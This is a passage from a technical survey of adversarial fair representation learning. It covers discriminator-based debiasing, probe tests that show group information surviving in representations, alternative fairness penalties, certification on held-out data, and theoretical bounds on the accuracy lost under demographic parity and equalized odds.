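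The choice matters much less if only one classifier will ever use R. A flexible enough encoder could compute any fair score that depends on the application and output only that score as R. R would then be group-invariant too, with no further loss of accuracy. Both designs can therefore reach the same classifier in principle, and any difference on a single task comes from how well training goes.

### The Heritage Health transfer test

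Madras and colleagues tested reuse of the representation on the Heritage Health dataset, which has insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over or under 70. The original label was whether the patient's Charlson Index, an estimate of the risk of dying in the next several years, was above zero. Each new task was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim that year for a particular group of medical conditions, and they used the ten most common groups.

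They trained LAFTR with the decoder on and the equalized odds discriminator, and set the weight of the original prediction task to zero because that worked better. Then they froze the encoder and trained a small network on R for each new task, using data the encoder had not seen and no fairness term. They did the same with representations from three other networks: one with no fairness measure, one with a fairness penalty, and one with a discriminator that received only the prediction and the label. A fifth network learned each new task directly from the records.

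The unfairness measure is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates, and the averages below come from the published values for the ten tasks:

| Source of the new classifier's input | Average unfairness | Tasks on which it was fairest |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.26 | 0 |
| Representation, no fairness measure | 0.24 | 1 |
| Representation, fairness penalty | 0.23 | 1 |
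| Representation, discriminator on predictions | 0.25 | 1 |
| Representation, LAFTR | 0.16 | 7 |

The discriminator on the predictions did no better than the fairness penalty, as the equivalence suggests, and neither helped much on tasks it was not trained for. LAFTR did help on those tasks, and its accuracy was only marginally worse than that of the other methods. Madras and colleagues report an average improvement over the original records of about 20%, but their task-by-task values give about 40%. LAFTR did not, however, remove age from R. A probe, which is a new network trained to recover age from the frozen representation, was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the representation with no fairness measure and roughly 74% for always giving the more common answer.

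The fairness on the new tasks is an empirical finding about ten related medical labels, and the bound did not guarantee it. The test measured equalized odds on the new labels, but the bound for equalized odds covers only the label that the discriminator received, here the Charlson Index. The bound for demographic parity does not involve Y, so it carries over to any new task. The comparison also changes more than the discriminator's input, since LAFTR could drop the original prediction task, which a discriminator that needs predictions can't do.

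### Recent studies

Researchers now usually combine a discriminator on R with other fairness measures, which makes it harder to tell how much the discriminator contributes.

Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, train a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They start from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and train it further on part of a dataset of 10,000 retinal images paired with clinical notes, then test it on another part. The discriminator receives the image features and has separate outputs for race, gender, ethnicity and language. FairEnc also penalizes mutual information between the features and these attributes, and uses a language model to delete or randomize demographic details in the notes.

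Compared with the original CLIP, the gap in positive predictions fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points between racial groups but grew from 5.3 to 7.3 points between ethnic groups. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it, rose from 68% to 74%.

Elhabebe and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed in turn. Averaged over the four attributes, the gap was 5.1 points for the full method and 6.4 without the discriminator, a difference about as large as the variation between their three runs. Removing either of the other two parts widened the gap more. The results were also sensitive to the discriminator's weight, which they set to 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10, the average gap was between 7.9 and 9.7 points, larger each time than with no discriminator.

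FairEnc also includes a small test of whether its features can be reused on new data. On 1,158 images of a different type from 656 patients in Egypt, a simple classifier trained on FairEnc's frozen features had a gap of 1.9 points between age groups, compared with 4.2 for CLIP, although FairEnc had never trained on age as a sensitive attribute. This time its AUC was lower than CLIP's, at 72% compared with 75%.

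*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a chest X-ray shows no disease, using images from two large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The network divides each image into patches, and a learned mask selects the patches most relevant to the diagnosis. The discriminator receives the features of the selected patches through gradient reversal. On MIMIC-CXR, the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate among racial groups was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for a plain network of the same type, and accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. But the same ratio for accuracy fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.922, and it also fell on CheXpert. The study can't show what the discriminator contributed, because its component test adds the discriminator and the mask together.

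In the third study, *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) learn rules that choose a treatment for each person. They attach the discriminator to the network's last hidden layer instead of its output, arguing that the layer's larger number of dimensions makes it easier to remove group information while keeping the information needed for the decision. They tested the method on records of heart catheterization, a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, and a stroke trial with 19,435 patients. In the stroke trial, the sensitive attribute was whether the patient lived in a richer country. The difference in how the two groups received the four treatments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.037 with FairITR and 0.224 with a conventional method of the same family. Patients' estimated outcomes were also slightly better with FairITR. However, a simpler method with the sensitive attribute deleted had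 a difference of 0.044, nearly as small.

Chen and colleagues prove that any output layer gives fair decisions at the optimum of the game, but the proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity, and theirs is linear. A linear discriminator can do no better than chance once each number in the hidden representation has the same average in both groups, even if the distributions still differ in other ways. FairITR also penalizes the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the network's outputs, which again equalizes averages, so the discriminator and the penalty serve much the same purpose. Removing either one increased the disparity in both datasets where they tried it. Strengthening the covariance penalty reduced the disparity steadily, while strengthening the discriminator reduced it only up to a point and then generally increased it.

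The clearest measurement of the discriminator's own effect comes from an earlier study by the same group. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, set individual prices for users of a Slovak social network, with simulated demand. Their discriminator tries to infer gender from the representation that the network computes for each user, and a separate penalty acts on the difference between men's and women's average prices. In the two regional samples that difference was as follows:

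| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 5.80 | 1.65 |
| Discriminator only | 3.41 | 1.03 |
| Price penalty only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The discriminator alone removed about 40% of the difference in each region, while the penalty alone removed 94% in one and 85% in the other. The comparison favours the penalty because the penalty acts directly on the quantity in the table. Still, for a company that only needs equal average prices from one model, the penalty is simpler and more effective. A discriminator on R is more useful when other people will build on the representation, but the pricing study did not test that.

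## What the discriminator misses, and why training is unstable

LAFTR's bound on unfairness holds for the best possible discriminator, but training yields a particular one, which may not be the best. If that discriminator predicts sex no better than chance, the representation R may still contain information about sex that it fails to detect.

### How group information can survive

The discriminator may be too weak to detect information that R contains. Suppose R consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, which always have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Each number is positive for half of the men and half of the women, so a linear discriminator trained with cross-entropy learns to give everyone a probability of 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and a network with a hidden layer can learn that.

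The encoder may also change faster than the discriminator can adapt. Suppose R is a single number, positive for men and negative for women. Once the discriminator has learned this rule, the encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs. The discriminator relearns, and the encoder swaps them back. Over training, the discriminator is right about half the time, even though R reveals almost everyone's sex at almost any moment.

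A probe trained on a frozen encoder can detect information that the discriminator missed because the encoder kept changing during training. If the discriminator missed the information because it was too weak, only a more powerful probe can detect it.

### Probes on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the test that later work builds on. Their encoder read tweets, and a classifier predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. The sentiment labels came from emojis, which they removed from the text. A discriminator with gradient reversal was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age group. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was always 50%. The race labels came from an automatic method based partly on wording, which makes race unusually easy to recover from the text.

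After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same design as the discriminator, on the same tweets:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without and with discriminator | Probe, without discriminator | Probe, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
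| Mention, age | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The discriminator's accuracy was within four points of 50% in every row. Training against it removed 59% of the leakage about race in the sentiment task, but only 16% of the leakage about gender. Since the probe had no more capacity than the discriminator, capacity can't explain the difference between their results.

Overfitting by the encoder doesn't explain the leakage either. If the encoder had removed race only from the tweets it trained on, probes would fail on those tweets. But when tested on encoder training tweets that the probes hadn't seen, they predicted race with 58% to 64% accuracy. On 166,000 new tweets in the sentiment task, the probe reached 59.7%. Part of the leakage seems to come from rare words. Tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes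 disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updated the encoder's representations of those words too seldom to remove their association with race.

### Larger, heavier and multiple discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg then tried strengthening the discriminator. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 didn't help with race in the sentiment task. For gender, the largest layer worked best, lowering the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units worked best, and 5,000 did worse than the original 300. Increasing the discriminator's weight also helped in some cases, but at five times the default weight, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%.

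Using several discriminators with different random starting weights worked somewhat better. Five brought the probe's accuracy down to 54.8% for race and 54.1% for gender. But the probe predicted race more accurately with two discriminators than with one, and with ten the model could not learn the main task at all. Sampling error on 10,000 test tweets is about half a percentage point, so most of this erratic pattern must come from training.

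They also tried a harder case, in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. With a single discriminator, the probe's accuracy was 60.6%. Every larger discriminator left more leakage, and using five discriminators lowered the probe's accuracy only to 58.6%.

Adding discriminators achieves little if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore penalize overlap between them:

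L_diff = λ Σ ‖H_iᵀH_j‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of different discriminators and H_i holds the hidden features that discriminator i computes for a batch. The penalty is zero when the features of different discriminators are orthogonal, so each is pushed to find its own way of detecting the group. They tested this on a similarly skewed set of tweets, with a balanced test set and ten runs per method:

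| | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap | Linear probe on R | Linear probe on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The orthogonal ensemble had the smallest gaps, and its true positive gap varied about half as much between runs as those of the other two adversarial methods. Accuracy could rise along with fairness because the link between race and sentiment existed only in the training data.

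But the probe recovered race from R almost as well as before, even though the discriminators had been trained on R. Han and colleagues partly attribute this to the pre-trained part of their encoder, which they kept frozen. Their method therefore made one classifier considerably fairer, but nobody should reuse R as if it contained no information about race.

### Later leakage tests

More recent experiments have found the same problem outside text. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial methods that alter movement-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognizable. The discriminators trained alongside these methods scored between 0% and 18% on normalized accuracy for gender, while new classifiers trained afterwards scored between 56% and 66%. The goal was privacy, but the methods use the same kind of adversarial training.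 *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a plain logistic regression recovered considerable attribute information after adversarial training. It gives two possible reasons, the discriminator's limited capacity and the correlation between the attribute and the target.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) points out that a failed probe doesn't prove invariance, because a stronger one might succeed. Gupta and colleagues found in experiments that judging representations by whether the sensitive attribute can be predicted from them could make unfair ones look fair. A successful probe is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage than a failed one is of invariance.

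Even a truly group-invariant representation can still serve some groups better than others. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four networks that predict whether a student will get the next question right. The audit used 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi and about 167,000 assessment results from the Open University. Its fairness measure is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold varies. This area measures whether the network ranks one group's answers more accurately than the other's.

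At full strength, the discriminator's loss was within 0.005 nats of its chance level. Yet in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the area changed by at most 0.0015, from starting values of 0.015 to 0.023. In the eighth, it fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but the network's AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711. At weaker settings, both numbers barely changed for that network, so no setting in between was useful.

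The discriminator's loss is weak evidence that the representation was invariant, given Elazar and Goldberg's findings. Even an invariant representation might not have closed this gap. If one group's records are noisier, a network can give both groups the same distribution of scores and still rank people in that group less accurately. Dang and colleagues suggest noisy labels and uneven data coverage as possible causes, and a discriminator can't fix either.

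### Why training goes in circles

A small model shows why the two networks may never settle. Let R equal e for men and −e for women, and let the discriminator multiply R by a weight w and convert the result to a probability. Its loss is then

L_A = log(1 + exp(−we)).

The discriminator lowers this loss by moving w in the direction of e. The encoder raises it by moving e in the direction of −w. When both take very small steps of equal size, e² + w² stays constant, so the pair (e, w) moves in a circle around the point where both are zero. The encoder reaches e = 0, where R contains nothing about sex, but w is not zero at that point, so the encoder continues to the other side, which swaps the signs as in the earlier example.

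When the pair is updated simultaneously in larger steps, as in gradient reversal, its distance from the centre grows at every step. Alternating the updates cancels most of this growth, but the pair still circles. Real networks have thousands of weights and a classification loss as well, so they won't trace neat circles, but the model explains how a discriminator's accuracy can fluctuate around 50% without the group information disappearing.

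*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi et al.) argues that training the discriminator fully before each encoder step does not solve the problem, because the gradients that reach the encoder become too small. In the model, the encoder's gradient has size w/(1 + exp(we)). With e = 1, it falls from 0.27 when w = 1 to 0.0005 when w = 10, so a discriminator that separates the groups very well gives the encoder almost no signal for making them harder to separate.

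Even the best discriminator fails to give a useful gradient only while the groups are almost perfectly separable, which is most likely early in training. Taking several discriminator steps per classifier step, as FR-Train does, is a compromise between training the discriminator too little to keep up with the classifier and training it so much that its gradient stops being useful.

### The FFB benchmark

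How much this matters in practice depends on how well the alternatives work. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness methods under identical conditions, because earlier papers had prepared the same data differently and reported accuracies on the Adult dataset that differed by as much as 17 percentage points. The methods included adversarial debiasing, LAFTR and several penalties that need no discriminator. The 45,079 experiments used 14 main datasets, ten tabular and four of face images, with some further tests on text.

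For most methods, a larger fairness weight made predictions fairer but somewhat less accurate. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, because its results were scattered with no consistent trade-off, and changing the weight did not control them reliably. LAFTR had the most stable fairness during training, so the instability doesn't affect every adversarial design equally. Fairness fluctuated more than accuracy for the other methods too, at least on tabular and image data.

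FFB trained its adversarial methods with gradient reversal, so its result is a reason for caution about the standard version but weaker evidence about versions with several discriminator steps, the projection, or a carefully scheduled α. The more recent comparison by Simson and colleagues was more favorable to adversarial training but also found its results uneven.

The best overall trade-off in FFB came from a penalty called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), though it did less well on images. It compares every pair of people in a batch of n:

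HSIC = (1/n²) Σ k(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) l(a_i, a_j),

where k measures how similar two people's predictions are and l how similar their groups are, both after subtracting averages. The sum is large when members of the same group tend to get similar predictions. If k and l simply multiply their two inputs, HSIC is the squared covariance between prediction and group, which detects only a difference in averages. A Gaussian k, which falls off with the distance between two predictions, also detects differences in the shape of the distributions.

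Because HSIC is a formula, the classifier can be trained to minimize it by ordinary gradient descent, without training a discriminator. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of such penalties. However, the number of comparisons needed to compute HSIC grows with the square of the batch size.

HSIC's lead has not gone unchallenged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that compares the two groups' distributions of predictions, p and q, through

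D(p, q) = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)].

It is zero when the distributions are identical. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute and over ten splits of the data, HSIC reduced the demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and the new penalty reduced it to 2.4. But HSIC widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to 18.5 points, while the new penalty narrowed it to about 2.3 with slightly better accuracy (83.3% compared with 82.9%). An older penalty based on mutual information had the smallest parity gap, at 0.7 points. The choice of penalty clearly matters, although none was best on every measure and Liu and colleagues were testing their own method.

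### Estimating mutual information directly

These penalties suit a single classifier's predictions. For a representation that others will reuse, one can try to estimate the mutual information between R and A and minimize that. Ragonesi and colleagues do this with a second network T, which receives R together with a value of A. In half of its input the two belong to the same person, and in the other half A has been shuffled. T is trained to maximize

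E_true[T(R, A)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(R, A)],

which can never exceed the true mutual information. T can train to convergence before every encoder step, they argue, without causing the vanishing gradients of a discriminator. This addresses the instability, but the estimate is still a lower bound, with the same weakness as an ordinary discriminator's score.

Gupta and colleagues approach the quantity from above. Since R depends only on the applicant's record X and random noise, knowing A adds nothing about R once X is known. It follows that

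I(R; A) = I(R; X) − I(R; X | A).

The first term on the right is everything that R reveals about the record, and the second is what it still reveals when A is known. The difference is what R reveals about A. Comparing the distribution of R with a fixed normal distribution gives an upper bound on the first term. A network that tries to match each R to its original record, among records of people in the same group, gives a lower bound on the second. Together these give an upper bound on I(R; A), so lowering that bound limits the group information in R. A weak matching network makes the bound looser but does not make R look fairer than it is. However, this is guaranteed only for the true averages, which training estimates from a finite sample.

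### Linear erasure

If later users will apply only linear classifiers to R, there is a much simpler solution. For two groups, one can remove from every R its component along the difference between the groups' average representations. Both groups then have the same average, and no linear discriminator can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores R. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's R with their group's average cannot increase a linear discriminator's loss. After the removal that average is the same for everyone, so the discriminator would give everyone the same prediction.

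Linear erasure doesn't require adversarial training. LEACE, a method from 2023, does it with a single closed-form calculation. An older method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes whatever direction it uses. Han, Baldwin and Cohn included INLP in their tweet experiment, where it left the least leakage in R. The linear probe's accuracy on R fell to 66.6%, compared with 84% or more after adversarial training. But task accuracy was only 68.5%, and INLP's predictions were less fair than the orthogonal ensemble's, with a true positive gap of 25.1 points, about three times as large.

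Linear erasure can miss information that a nonlinear classifier can use. In the opening example with two numbers, both groups already have the same average, so linear erasure would leave R unchanged, and a nonlinear classifier could still identify everyone's sex.

### Testing a representation on held-out data

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that uses an adversary for both training and a final test. The user chooses the largest acceptable demographic parity gap ε and an error probability δ. FRG then returns an encoder that should keep the gap within ε for every later classifier with probability at least 1 − δ, or reports that it found no solution.

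FRG sets aside part of the training data, 10% in the experiments. It uses the rest to train an encoder against an adversary, and then to train a second adversary on the finished representation. The second adversary guesses the group of each person in the held-out data. As in the proof of LAFTR's bound, these guesses can be treated as a classifier's predictions, so the difference between the groups in how often the adversary makes a given guess is that classifier's parity gap. FRG computes a confidence interval for this gap with Student's t-test and accepts the encoder only if the whole interval lies within ε of zero.

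Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the adversary guesses "man" for 53% of the men and 50% of the women. The estimated gap is 3 percentage points. With δ = 0.1, the interval extends about 3.7 points either way, so its upper end is 6.7 points, and the encoder passes at ε = 0.08 but fails at ε = 0.04. Even if the measured gap were zero, guaranteeing a gap below one point would take at least 13,500 people from each group at similar guessing rates.

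If the encoder fails, FRG doesn't test another one on the same held-out data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

The proof doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained, so a lender could test a LAFTR encoder the same way. It assumes that the data are independent samples from the population in which people will use the encoder, that the held-out sample is large enough for the t-test, and that the final adversary is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues approximate the best possible adversary with an independently trained network, so a later classifier could still exploit something that this network missed. They considered avoiding this assumption by using theoretical upper bounds like that of Gupta and colleagues, but found them too loose to be practical. However, the final adversary trains on a fixed encoder, so it doesn't have to adapt to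 a changing one.

The tests of FRG used Adult, Heritage Health and newer census data from California, with each method trained on 20 randomly drawn training sets and δ = 0.1. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. LAFTR and several other methods often exceeded ε on new data even after passing on a validation set, especially when the later task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. With only 20 runs, these rates are rough. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would have about a one in five chance of failing at most twice.

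FARE, an earlier method that also provides certificates, stayed within the limits too, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than those requested. FRG tended to predict better than FARE when ε was small. On the California data, where the sensitive attribute was marital status with five categories, the thresholds ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, so even a certified encoder could allow a gap of 16 percentage points or more.

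## The accuracy lost when base rates differ

A better discriminator can make a classifier more reliably fair, but it can't remove the loss of accuracy caused by different base rates in the data. If high incomes are more common among men than among women, a classifier that predicts them at the same rate for both groups must misclassify some people.

### The bound and its proof

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how large this cost must be. Write p_m and p_w for the base rates of men and women, and Err_m and Err_w for the classifier's error rates in the two groups. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

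Err_m + Err_w ≥ |p_m − p_w|.

The proof starts with a single group. If 30% of men have high incomes and the classifier predicts a high income for only 20% of men, it must miss at least 10% of them. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions. Under parity both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, q, so

Err_m ≥ |p_m − q| and Err_w ≥ |p_w − q|.

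For any q, the distances from q to p_m and p_w add up to at least the distance between p_m and p_w. This argument does not depend on the network, the inputs or the training, so the bound holds for every algorithm.

In the Adult test set used by Zhang and colleagues, 590 of 5,421 women (10.9%) and 3,256 of 10,860 men (30.0%) have high incomes. The gap is 19.1 percentage points, so under parity at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more.

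Even someone who knew every income would have to make errors under parity. The lowest overall error would come from predicting every man's income correctly and predicting a high income for 30% of women, the same rate as for men, which would be wrong for about 1,035 women. The overall error would be only 6.4%, but the error among women would be 19.1%. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error can hide a large error in the smaller group.

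The bound constrains ordinary classifiers much less. Before debiasing, the logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues misclassified 7.1% of women and 17.4% of men. These rates add up to 24.5%, which already satisfies the bound, so the bound doesn't imply that parity would make this classifier less accurate. It only rules out a fair classifier that is nearly perfect for both groups.

### When parity is only approximate

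If the classifier makes positive predictions at different rates for the two groups, the same argument gives a weaker bound:

Err_m + Err_w ≥ |p_m − p_w| − (the demographic parity gap).

On the Adult test set, allowing a gap of 5 points lowers the bound from 19.1% to 14.1%. For a representation R, one can subtract the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R instead of the gap. This distance is the best score LAFTR's discriminator can achieve. The bound therefore allows a more accurate classifier when R retains group information.

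Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on Adult, with a discriminator on the last hidden layer, and increased the discriminator's weight. In their version of the data the base rates were 31.0% and 11.3%, from which the last column follows:

| Discriminator's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference between group errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
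| No discriminator | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 | 18.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 11.6 | 19.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 | 2.8 | 16.9% |

Most of the parity gap disappeared while overall error rose by less than one point. Ding and colleagues found that Adult's high income threshold makes parity possible with little loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error and hardly narrowed the gap. The bound rose by only 0.4 points between those two rows, so it can't explain the extra error, which probably comes from the training.

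### The lowest possible error

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, later replaced the bound with the exact minimum error a classifier can reach under demographic parity. Their result covers any number of groups and classes, and it allows noisy labels. The classifier may use A and make random choices.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the minimum for each permitted gap. They need only each person's group and the probability that the person's label is positive. Without a fairness constraint, the best classifier predicts "yes" when this probability is at least one half. If men are the favoured group, the best classifier with a limited parity gap uses the thresholds

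1/2 + λ/(2π_m) for men and 1/2 − λ/(2π_w) for women,

where π_m and π_w are the groups' shares of the population and a larger λ gives a smaller gap. With twice as many men as women and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 57.5% and 35%. The women's threshold moves twice as far because one more "yes" for a woman narrows the gap twice as much as one fewer for a man.

On Adult, Sharma and colleagues estimated their curve from the probabilities of a logistic regression, and it lay below the curves of all the fairness methods they compared it with. A better model of income could lower it further. The thresholds also require A for every new applicant. Where a lender may use A for this, a discriminator adds little for a single decision. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites a result by Cruz and Hardt that methods acting on the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off than separate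 thresholds on the best available classifier.

### Does invariance equalize the error rates?

Zhao and Gordon also proved a positive result. Let n_m and n_w be the error rates of the best possible decision rule for each group, d the total variation distance between the groups' inputs or representations, and e the rate at which the two best rules disagree, measured in whichever group makes it smaller. Then every classifier satisfies

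|Err_m − Err_w| ≤ n_m + n_w + d + e.

Training for invariance reduces d. If the labels also contain little noise and the best rules for men and women nearly coincide, the two error rates must be close.

But this guarantee is weak when base rates differ. The inequality holds for every classifier, including one that predicts a low income for everybody, whose error rate in each group is the base rate. The right-hand side can therefore never be smaller than the base-rate gap. On Adult, the theorem can't guarantee a difference below about 19 points, yet the network without a discriminator had a difference of only 11.5. Adding the discriminator barely reduced this, to 11.2 at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon attribute the slow decrease to noise and to differences between the groups' best decision rules.

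### Aligning representations within each label class

When base rates differ, demographic parity excludes the perfect classifier, because that classifier's parity gap equals the base-rate gap. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, therefore align the groups separately within each label class. Among people with high incomes, R should have the same distribution for men and women, and likewise among people with low incomes. Any classifier that uses only R then satisfies equalized odds. Its parity gap can be as large as the base-rate gap, so the lower bound on the errors falls to zero.

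CFAIR uses two discriminators, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. LAFTR's version for equalized odds uses a single discriminator that also receives Y. CFAIR also replaces the usual classification loss with the balanced error rate, the sum of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). In practice, it minimizes cross-entropy with each class weighted by the inverse of its frequency.

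The balanced loss is there to equalize the groups' overall error rates, which equalized odds does not do by itself. A group with base rate p has an error rate of p·FNR + (1 − p)·FPR. If both groups have the same FPR and FNR, subtracting one group's error rate from the other's gives

|Err_m − Err_w| = |p_m − p_w| · |FPR − FNR|.

After Zhang and colleagues trained for equalized odds on Adult, the overall FPR was 6.8% and the FNR was 43.7%. The formula predicts that the groups' error rates differ by 7.0 points, and the actual difference was 7.3. To close the gap between the groups, the classifier must bring its FPR and FNR closer together, and the balanced loss encourages this by giving both classes equal importance.

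On the Adult dataset, CFAIR reduced the difference between the groups' error rates almost to zero at the highest discriminator weight, while LAFTR and the other methods stayed at around 12 points. But CFAIR lost considerable accuracy. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so training with a loss that weights both classes equally produces many false positives in exchange for missing fewer high earners. COMPAS is more balanced, with 47% positive labels, and CFAIR had the best trade-off of the methods tested on it, though all of them lost accuracy as the discriminator's weight increased.

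A variant with the ordinary classification loss but the same two discriminators came closer to equalized odds on the Adult dataset than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the separate discriminators and the use of cross-entropy instead of absolute error.

### Removing group information both ways

One might hope to combine the two goals, so that R has the same distribution in both groups overall and also within each label class. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that such a representation is useless for predicting Y when base rates differ. (The title refers to another theorem in the paper, that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness.)

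The result assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome, and base rates that differ and are neither 0 nor 1. It puts no restriction on the encoder. Let P₁ be the distribution of R among people with positive labels and P₀ the distribution among people with negative labels. By assumption, both are the same for men and women. Each group's overall distribution is a mixture of the two:

men: p_m P₁ + (1 − p_m) P₀, women: p_w P₁ + (1 − p_w) P₀.

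The overall distributions must also match, so the difference between these mixtures, (p_m − p_w)(P₁ − P₀), must be zero. Since the base rates differ, P₁ must equal P₀, so R contains no information about the outcome.

Suppose the lender's R has some value for 50% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default, whatever their sex. With base rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, this value occurs for 38% of men and 32% of women, so a discriminator can use it to predict sex. The value would be uninformative about sex only if it were equally common among people who repay and people who default.

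Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that the result "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That seems too strong, because LAFTR and most other adversarial methods are designed to meet only one of the two conditions, and meeting just one can still leave useful information in R. The conflict was also already known, and they credit it to a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Their more useful contribution is a limit on how much predictive signal remains when training only partly removes group information.

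For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the demographic parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. The signal in a group is the difference between its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate. In both groups,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_m − p_w|.

For a whole representation, a kernel-based distance between distributions replaces these differences in rates. On the Adult test set, a lender that allowed a total unfairness ε + ρ of 2 points could have a TPR at most 10.5 points above its FPR. After training for equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues' classifier had a total unfairness of about 11 points, which allows a gap of up to 58 points between TPR and FPR, and its actual gap was 49 points.

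The trade-off curve starts as a straight line. Points on the line come from taking a representation that satisfies equalized odds exactly and replacing it with a constant for a random fraction of people, which shrinks the signal and the parity gap in the same proportion. The line ends at the largest signal possible under exact equalized odds. Beyond that point, extra signal brings more unfairness than extending the line would predict. On the Adult dataset, the line ended at a signal of 63 points, which requires a parity gap of nearly 13 points. Satisfying equalized odds exactly lost no signal in the group that was harder to predict, but it did lose signal in the other group, where the best threshold rule reached 73 points.

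Adversarial encoders and two other kinds of fair encoder mostly fell well below the line on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data. No encoder could be above it, because the bound follows from algebra, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison with the best rules also puts the encoders at a disadvantage, because those rules used A and maximized TPR − FPR, whereas the classifier on the encoders' features used an ordinary threshold of one half.

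The paper also bounds the overall error under equalized odds. If p is the overall share of positive labels, the error is at least

min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − ε / |p_m − p_w|).

In the Adult test set, p is 23.6%. Adding exact parity (ε = 0) raises the error to at least 23.6%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

### When the labels themselves are biased

In all of these bounds, an error is a prediction that disagrees with the recorded label. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that studies of the trade-off have seldom examined this definition of accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024) goes further and argues that the trade-off is false because researchers measure accuracy on data they assume to be biased.

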